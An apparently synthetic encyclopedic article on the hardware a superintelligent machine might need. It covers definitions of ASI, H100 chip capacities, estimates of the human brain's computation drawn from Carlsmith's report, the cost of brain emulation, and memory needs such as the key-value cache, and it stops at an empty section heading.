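# Hardware requirements for superintelligent machines, including quantum and neuromorphic proposals

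## What superintelligence and a hardware requirement mean

A superintelligent machine is a hypothetical computer system that outperforms people, including large groups of specialists, at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Its hardware requirement is the processors, memory, data links and electricity it would need. Some researchers estimate this by counting the signals in the human brain and working out what computer could match them. Others scale up from what existing AI systems use. A smaller number of researchers propose replacing ordinary chips with neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons, or with quantum computers, which use the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems in fewer steps. Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so every figure is an estimate. Published estimates differ by several factors of ten, partly because of real uncertainty and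 partly because the estimators have different machines in mind and are answering different questions about them.

### AGI, ASI and the forms superintelligence could take

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not qualify as ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain. A system that matched experts in every domain without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI.

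"Large groups of experts" is vague, so Genewein and colleagues add a more concrete criterion. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should need at most a tenth of the time. That many experts is roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle build an ASI to solve the problem and never lose. At the lower end of this criterion, the machine must outperform 100,000 person-years of expert work in about one year, which a later section converts into a number of chips.

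The bar does not specify how the machine is organised, though its organisation matters a good deal for hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far outstrips that of any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

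The speed form needs hardware that can run a single train of thought quickly, which in practice means moving data quickly. The collective form needs a large total amount of computing power and memory, but the individual parts can be slow. It is also limited by the need to split work into pieces that can proceed in parallel and by the need for its members to communicate, as Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book. In Grace's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner.

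Bostrom did not always count collectives as superintelligent, and *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of running copies. They think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, were an ASI. They leave open whether copies of one model working together achieve more than the sum of their separate efforts.

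Quality superintelligence has the least predictable hardware needs. If better thinking comes from a bigger model, storing the model takes more memory and creating it takes more computation. If it comes from a better algorithm, it might take no extra hardware. *Building Safer AGI* notes that a machine whose hardware limits it to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argued that faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence, but that the two are hard to separate. He reasoned that an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not has more time to think before each decision, and so tends to decide better.

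### What an AI chip does

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads a block of weights from memory, multiplies the numbers that represent the input by those weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer of the network, which repeats the process with different weights. These memory reads, multiplications and additions make up nearly all the work. The sums from the last layer give a score for every possible next token.

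The Nvidia H100, a chip that the company announced in 2022, will serve as the example throughout. Nvidia has since released faster ones, but the H100 remains a convenient unit. Its arithmetic happens mostly in 528 "tensor cores", which NVIDIA (2022) describes as specialised circuits for multiplying and adding whole matrices, that is, grids of numbers. Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and hold the weights. A much smaller store on the chip itself, 50 megabytes, keeps data that the processor will need again soon. The main figures on NVIDIA's product page are these:

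| Quantity | What it measures | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | Operations on pairs of 16-bit numbers per second (FLOP/s) | about 10^15 |
| Memory capacity | How much data fits beside the processor | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | Data moved between memory and processor per second | 3.35 terabytes |
| Chip-to-chip link | Data exchanged with other H100s per second | 900 gigabytes |
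| Power | Electricity drawn at full load | up to 700 watts |

The product page lists the chip's speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS, or nearly 2×10^15 floating-point operations per second. That number assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, which gives the usual figure of 10^15. The chip does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

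A chip can have plenty of one resource and still be limited by another. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all the weights, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, comes to 140 billion operations, which the chip can do in about 0.07 milliseconds. The processor could therefore work about 300 times faster than memory can supply the weights, and the user gets at most 48 tokens per second, however fast the tensor cores are.

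Operators get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads a block of weights, applies it to a large batch of conversations, and then fetches the next block. This greatly increases total output but doesn't speed up any single conversation, and each conversation needs some working memory of its own, of which this chip has only ten gigabytes left. For the same reason, many slow thinkers are much cheaper to run than one fast thinker, so existing chips suit a collective superintelligence better than a speed superintelligence. To speed up a single train of thought, engineers can spread the weights over many chips that read their shares simultaneously, but the chips must then exchange results over links with about a quarter of the bandwidth of their own memory. Genewein and colleagues list this among the possible bottlenecks on the way to ASI, because the time spent moving data can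 come to dominate as models grow.

Power matters because someone has to supply it and carry away the heat. At 700 watts, an H100 uses nearly 17 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling. Dividing its power by its peak speed gives about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per 16-bit operation.

### Training and running

A neural network uses hardware at two stages, training and running. During training, the computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, compares its output with the desired output, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Running the network means using the trained weights to produce answers.

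Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while running compute is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. Ten thousand H100s working at peak speed for 100 days would perform about 9×10^25 operations. Real runs perform fewer because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data. In principle, a thousand chips could reach the same total in 1,000 days, so a developer can meet a training requirement with fewer chips by taking longer. There is much less room to do this when running a system, because one that takes ten times as long over each answer may have the same abilities but no longer meets a definition of ASI that includes speed.

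Confusing the hardware needed to create a system with the hardware needed to run it can put an estimate out by many factors of ten. The main question in the essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) concerns only running a human-level system, so someone could accept its answer and still believe that creating the system would take an enormous data centre. Whoever owns the machines that trained a model can usually also run a great many copies of it.

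The line between training a model and running it may blur. Developers now have models use large amounts of computation to reason before answering, which shifts some of the computing load from training to running. Current models stop changing once training ends, and Genewein and colleagues list this lack of continual learning among the gaps that researchers are trying to close. A machine that kept learning while in use would need hardware for both training and running at once.

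### Sufficient, minimum, and first

A hardware requirement for superintelligence can mean the hardware that would be sufficient, the minimum hardware needed, or the hardware the first superintelligent system will use.

Hardware is sufficient for superintelligence if some program running on it would be superintelligent. The common argument is that however much computation the brain performs is evidently enough for human-level thought. Bostrom argued this way in 1998, estimated the brain's computation at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and concluded that adequate hardware would probably exist before 2025. But he also wrote, "Superintelligence requires software as well as hardware."

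The minimum is the least hardware on which some program could succeed, and the brain is a poor guide to it. I. J. Good, the mathematician who in the 1960s described how machines might improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion", suggested that the brain may perform far more operations per second than a computer made of reliable parts would need. In a passage that *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020) reproduces, he reasoned that because neurons fail, part of the brain's activity must be redundant. To establish a minimum, someone would have to rule out every program that needs less hardware, including those nobody has thought of. The 2023 essay is about something close to a minimum, since it assumes that the designers have already spent a few years making their algorithm more efficient.

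The first system's hardware will depend on its makers' budget, the chips they can get, and the efficiency of their program, which will probably be low at first. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has since fallen about threefold per year, and they give the same rate as a conservative figure for running models. If that rate held, a system that needed 10,000 chips on its first day would need about 40 five years later. These rates come from existing models and fixed tests, so applying them to an ASI is a guess.

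The claim that one ordinary computer would be enough is therefore compatible with the claim that the first ASI will fill a data centre. The minimum hardware can be less than what the first system uses, but never more. An estimate of sufficient hardware based on the brain could be higher or lower than what the first system uses, depending on whether the system's designers have found a more efficient method than evolution did.

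### Why the software has to come first

None of these questions has a numerical answer until someone specifies the software, because the number of operations depends on the program as well as the task. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines capability using the lowest cost at which anyone can complete a given task, within a given error tolerance, at a given date and at fixed prices. Capability is the average, over a fixed set of tasks, of the logarithm of the factor by which that cost has fallen. If every task becomes ten times cheaper, capability rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. This definition gives a cost for each task but no single figure for "intelligence". For his simulations, Burtsev sets AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8 on a scale from today's capability at 0 to the limit of the current research approach at 1, but he calls these values illustrative.

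The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, granted that their computers might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have" (quoted in Grabowska and Gunia, 2024, *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*). This turned out to be a poor forecast, since Genewein and colleagues credit the recent success of AI to training ever larger models with ever more computation, but nobody has refuted it as a claim about the minimum hardware needed.

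The hardware requirement is definite for one program, AIXI, which is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI scores higher than any other possible agent on a measure that averages performance over all computable tasks. It is incomputable, so no finite machine can run it. Some programs approximate AIXI, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step in ability.

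Any practical ASI would have to use some other program. Genewein and colleagues warn that if AI moves to a new kind of algorithm, its computation and energy needs are hard to predict, and earlier forecasts become nearly uninformative. An estimator therefore has to assume a program, usually one that works like the brain or one that works like today's language models, and the estimate can be no more reliable than that assumption.

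## How much computation the human brain performs

Most estimates of the hardware needed for a thinking machine start with the human brain, because it is the only system that can already perform every human cognitive task. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked only how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists, physicists and computer scientists. He warns that they were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures.

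### Enough is not the same as necessary

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computation to a builder estimating how many bricks a bridge will need by looking at one that already crosses the same river. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, the builder must also work out how many bricks would replace a given amount of steel, and a mistake in that conversion could make the estimate too low as well as too high.

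Neurons do not do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, so the brain's processing has to be converted into FLOP/s indirectly. The usual argument is that a computer model that reproduced certain processes in the brain would perform the same tasks as the brain. The FLOP/s needed to run that model would therefore be enough for those tasks, given the right software. The weak step is the claim that the model would perform the tasks, since a critic can reply that it leaves out something the brain relies on.

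Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, an estimate based on the brain is also evidence about the minimum computation those tasks need. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and he thinks "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has no single meaning, just as no number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge. Here, a brain-equivalent is whatever FLOP/s figure someone assumes is enough to match one brain.

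### Counting the signals between neurons

In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith says he puts the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's parts.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, chemicals cross the gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength, or weight, of that synapse. If the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires in turn. Carlsmith counts signals between cells because whatever happens inside a cell can matter to the rest of the brain only if it changes the signals that the cell sends. A model that gets every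 cell's signals right can leave out the rest of its chemistry. The sum is short:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second

10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Many earlier estimates assumed a much higher firing rate, such as the 100 spikes per second in Bostrom's 1998 estimate. Carlsmith thinks this is far too high, mainly because of the energy that spikes use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and he put the real average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at about 0.16. Experimenters often record higher rates, but their methods tend to pick out the most active cells. If the average turned out to be 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise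 tenfold.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes one addition, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for it. The high figure of 100 allows for more complex behavior. For example, the effect of a spike at a real synapse rises and fades over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP to model this.

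Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so one might expect the neurons themselves to add almost nothing to the bill. But the sum above charges for a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens about once a second or less, whereas a model may have to work out whether each neuron fires a thousand times a second. The cost then depends on how detailed the neuron model is:

| Neuron model | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
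|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial networks | 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 1 millisecond | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

Carlsmith suspects that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, because simpler models already predict the behaviour of neurons fairly well under some conditions. In one test, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed neuron model, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. But the evidence is incomplete, because many experimenters used neurons in a dish, and some injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the branching input fibres (dendrites), where much additional computation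 might take place.

Learning takes additional computation, because a system that learns has to compute how its synapses change. Simple rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the firing on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The usual way of training artificial networks takes about twice as much computation as running them. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, but he counts this among his largest uncertainties because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. This allowance does not change his overall range. Strictly, the three parts add up to about 3×10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but he regards those figures as misleadingly precise.

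The brain also signals through chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and through direct electrical junctions between cells. Non-neuronal cells called glia may also take part. Some of these clearly matter to what the brain can do, but Carlsmith doubts that they would add much to the computation. It may take about 400 spikes for a nerve ending to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a kind of slow chemical signal. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy. The electrical junctions are harder to dismiss because, if a model had to update them every millisecond, they would account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses.

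### What would push the count up or down

The most direct evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which takes about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^21 for the whole brain. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so that receptor seems to cause most of the difficulty.

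Carlsmith does not give this result much weight on its own. Beniaguev's group thought a smaller network might well do as well, and theirs had to match voltages and individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's abilities may not depend on. A system can also be hard to predict without being able to do much computation itself. His example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested trying to teach a single cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which would help settle the matter. If the neuron could learn to do this, the simple neuron models would be badly wrong.

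Counting synaptic computation only when spikes arrive affects the estimate as much as the choice of neuron model does. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even one FLOP per update would meet or exceed the top of Carlsmith's range. A 2009 simulation of the cortex instead updated its neurons at every time step but its synapses only when a spike arrived. This shortcut is accurate if nothing important happens at a synapse between spikes, but biologists don't yet know how much of a synapse's complex molecular machinery affects the signals.

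Attempts to simulate very small nervous systems show how little anyone knows about which details matter. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had their wiring diagram since 1986, but in 2020 no simulation yet behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, models built on the wiring diagram could reproduce specific behaviours (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). The difficulty of simulating the worm is poor evidence for a high FLOP/s figure, however, because computing power does not seem to limit the simulations.

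The count may also be too high, partly because of the redundancy that Good suspected. The brain seems to use large groups of noisy neurons to represent a single quantity. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons may vary along only about ten dimensions, in which case a model could perhaps track ten variables and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith says he would look into this first if he had more time.

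Counting parts also gives wrong estimates for machines that people understand. Nvidia's V100, an older chip than the H100, has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate its speed at 2×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s. If synapses are like transistors in this respect, the brain's useful computation could be well below 10^13 FLOP/s. Counting synapses could also underestimate the brain's computation if the parts that matter are smaller than synapses.

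The brain also had to evolve from slow, unreliable cells, within a limited volume and energy supply, and from instructions short enough to fit in a genome. Evolution could not discard the design and start again. Some of what neurons do may be a way around these constraints that an engineer would not need to copy. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger than the reasons for a higher one, and the 2023 essay on hardware for AGI, discussed in a later section, gives a lower figure than his.

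### Scaling up from vision

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computation the computer needs, and scales up to the whole brain, without modelling neurons. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a good candidate because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure its inputs and outputs. About a million fibres carry its signals to the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre signals edges or movement in one patch of the visual field, that each detection takes 100 calculations (a figure from his work on robot vision), and that the retina makes ten detections per second for each patch. That comes to 10^6 × 100 × 10, or 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so Moravec's figure implies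 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina can anticipate the position of a moving object, and it responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimated that two of these networks would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s to cover a whole human retina, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He calls this weak evidence that the range from his mechanistic method is too low. One of the networks needs about 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell if it predicts the handful of cells in a typical experiment, and about 10^7 if it predicts 2,500 cells. He used the lower figure but had no firm grounds for choosing it.

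The other candidate is the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. Artificial networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people can. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To turn this into a figure for the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of recognition, and how much larger the network would have to be to recognise things as reliably as people do. His middle guesses are 1% and 100 times. The visual cortex holds about 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of it is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. A network 100 times larger needs 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With his other guesses, the estimates run from 10^13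 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

This matches the mechanistic range closely, but the match is weak evidence, since Carlsmith admits that the guesses are largely invented. He compares asking what share of the visual cortex an image classifier replaces to asking what share of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. The answer also depends heavily on the task chosen. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and locates several objects in a picture, uses about 300 times as many operations per image as the classifier.

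### The brain's power supply as a ceiling

Erasing one bit of information takes at least 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A perfectly efficient computer with the brain's power supply could therefore do about 10^21 such operations per second. If it used the multiplication circuits of current chips, which erase about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, it could do about 10^19.

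These are upper limits for a computer that does ordinary arithmetic, and the brain may work differently. Carlsmith returns to the bridge to explain the problem. Suppose every brick takes a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is steel, the builder can learn almost nothing from the mortar. In principle, a computer can carry out long calculations while erasing hardly any bits. If the brain does that, matching it could take more FLOP/s than the upper limits allow.

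This is unlikely because neurons use so much energy. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 of these molecules per second, which would put the requirement below 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought the true requirement was far below the ceiling, though not all of them agreed. He accepts their view but points out that the best arguments for it are about how inefficient the brain's hardware is and make little use of the physical limit.

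### Comparing data traffic

Carlsmith deals only briefly with the communication method, which infers the brain's processing power from how fast it moves data, and he did not check the numbers. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 chip is faster on both counts, moving 10^12 bytes per second to its own memory and 3×10^11 to other chips. If the same comparison holds for processing, the brain needs no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

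The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's computation using a standard test of how fast a computer searches a large network of linked points. It counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one step of the search, which gives the brain 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second. At that ratio the brain would perform 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, at least a hundred times the figure from the V100 comparison. Both calculations assume that the brain evolved the same balance between moving and processing data that computer designers choose, and there is little reason to believe this.

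### The overall estimate

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for one brain | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes, neurons and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.01 to 100 |
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10 to 100,000 |
| Image classifier and visual cortex | 10^13 to 3×10^17 | 0.01 to 300 |
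| Energy ceiling, at one bit erased per FLOP | at most 7×10^21 | at most 7 million |
| Data traffic, compared with a V100 | at most 10^14 | at most 0.1 |
| Data traffic, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3×10^17 | 10 to 300 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s, or one H100, is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s, or a million H100s. The first conclusion is consistent with a nearly even chance that one H100 does too little arithmetic. It also doesn't imply that an actual H100 would be enough, because Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory, and fast enough links, to keep its processors busy.

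In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4×10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of the mechanistic range. If that range is right, at least one machine then had enough arithmetic speed to match a human brain, but its owners lacked the program to do it. All these estimates are for a single human mind.

### Why emulating a brain costs more

A machine could match the brain's abilities without working like a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the original, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would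 recall the memory or report that it had none.

An emulation takes more computation because it has to compute the internal steps whether or not they affect the result. For example, one group simulated the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about a million clock cycles per second. The simulation ran at about a thousand, on a computer that ran at a billion, so simulating each cycle took about a million cycles of the newer machine. A program that only had to give the same answers as the 6502 could have run much faster than the original chip.

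The computation needed to emulate a brain therefore depends on the level of detail. Carlsmith reports Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates: 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for a model that includes the cells' metabolism, and 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people thought the necessary level lay between spiking neurons and metabolism, though people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample. The estimates were also rough. Carlsmith notes that the 10^18 figure doesn't fit the method behind the others, which would give 10^19 (10^15 components × 10 FLOP each × 1,000 updates per second). The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules would need about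 4×10^29 FLOP/s.

Most of this range doesn't matter for building a machine that is only meant to be capable, because the high figures for emulation depend on how faithful the copy has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful copy needs, with candidates including glia, electrical junctions and particular proteins. Researchers have already used large clusters of graphics chips to simulate networks of much simplified neurons approaching the scale of the human brain. For brains of mammalian size, the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips, not processing speed.

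## Memory and storage

One H100 may do enough arithmetic to match a human brain, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. A hardware estimate based only on operations per second could therefore be too low by a factor of a thousand, depending on how much data the machine has to store. Researchers disagree about how much storage is needed even to match the brain.

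### What a language model has to store

A running language model needs memory for its weights and for a record of the text it is working on. Training also requires memory for several more numbers per weight. The developer needs long-term storage for training data, saved versions of the model and any records the system makes while it works.

A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes methods that use only 3 or 4 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy. Any number of users can share one copy of the weights.

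Users can't share the record of the text, which engineers call the key-value cache. When the model reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information they take from it. To produce the next token, each layer compares the newest token with the keys of all the earlier ones and blends their values in proportion to the match. Recomputing every key and value for each new token would waste a lot of arithmetic, so the chip keeps them in memory. Patel and Singh give the size of the cache for one conversation:

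bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

For each token of text, every key-value head in a language model stores one key and one value. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released openly, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers, so each token adds about a third of a megabyte. A conversation of 4,096 tokens needs 1.3 gigabytes of memory, and one of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 43 gigabytes.

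Older designs needed a much larger cache. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, each of the 96 attention heads had its own keys and values. If GPT-3 could have accepted a text as long as a novel, its cache would have taken 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 for its weights. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and compressed the keys and values into a shorter list, which makes the cache about ten times smaller than if every head had its own.

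A collective superintelligence would need a lot of memory for caches, because every working copy needs its own. If 100,000 copies of Llama 3 70B each had a novel's worth of text in context, their caches would take 4.3 million gigabytes, or all the memory of about 54,000 H100s. Contexts are also getting longer. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that long sessions by AI agents now dominate the work of running models. Their benchmark uses contexts of a million tokens, and more than 95% of the cache needed at each step already exists from earlier steps. At a million tokens, the cache of a model shaped like Llama 3 70B would take 330 gigabytes, more than twice the size of its weights. The operator has to store this cache between steps or compute it again.

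Training a model takes more memory per weight than running it. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which indicates how to adjust it, and keeps running averages of past gradients to steady the adjustments. Reddi (2026) calculates the memory needed in *MLSYS·IM*, a program for estimating what AI hardware can do. The usual method stores a 16-bit weight, a 16-bit gradient, a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight and two 32-bit averages, for a total of 16 bytes. Llama 3 70B therefore needs 1.1 terabytes during training, which fills 14 H100s, while an 8-bit copy for running the model fits on one.

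The training program also has to keep each layer's intermediate results until it has worked out the error. By the formula in Reddi's program, these results take up about 1.9 terabytes for one training example of 8,192 tokens in a model of this shape. Discarding the bulkiest results and recomputing them when needed cuts this to about 180 gigabytes, and developers usually accept the extra arithmetic.

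Long-term storage is the least demanding of the four, at least for text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which take up 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A saved version of the 70-billion-weight model, with the averages needed to resume training, takes 840 gigabytes. A developer who saved one every hour for 100 days and deleted none would need 2 petabytes. A system that wrote 50 tokens per second for a year and kept them all would fill about 6 gigabytes, and 100,000 such systems would fill 630 terabytes. Images take far more room, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the microscope data for a map of even a small mammal's brain can reach an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

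### From on-chip memory to flash

No kind of memory is large, fast and cheap at once, so computers combine several. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures for HBM, ordinary memory (DDR5) and flash, which keeps its contents without power. The table's on-chip memory figures are for the Groq 3, a chip that NVIDIA sells for generating text quickly. The prices are based on chip prices in a late-2026 TechRadar news report, *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, and the flash price is for an older type of chip.

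| Memory | Capacity | Speed | Time to read all of it | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory, one Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3 microseconds | not sold separately |
| HBM4, one stack | 48 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 29 milliseconds | about $32 |
| DDR5, one module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | about $24 |
| Flash, one card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes | about $2 |

For a language model, the time needed to read the whole memory matters most, because a dense model uses all its weights for every token. A dense model that filled a flash card would produce one token every 17 minutes. Flash suits training data, saved versions of the model and other data that the chip seldom reads. Ordinary memory can hold caches for paused conversations. According to Nvidia, a rack of its newest chips, called Rubin, has 20.7 terabytes of HBM and up to 54 terabytes of ordinary memory.

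The main drawback of on-chip memory is its small capacity. Cerebras and Groq designed chips that kept whole models on the chip, but Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and both companies had to add external memory. A rack of 256 Groq 3 chips has only 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory in total, so holding a one-terabyte model there would take eight racks.

Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash the way manufacturers stack HBM. Each stack would hold about 512 gigabytes, roughly ten times as much as an HBM stack, and would be as fast to read. But flash wears out if it is written to too often, and it is slow to deliver small pieces of data. The stacks could hold weights, which don't change while a model runs, or a library that changes slowly, but not the key-value cache, which grows with every token.

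### Why processors outran memory

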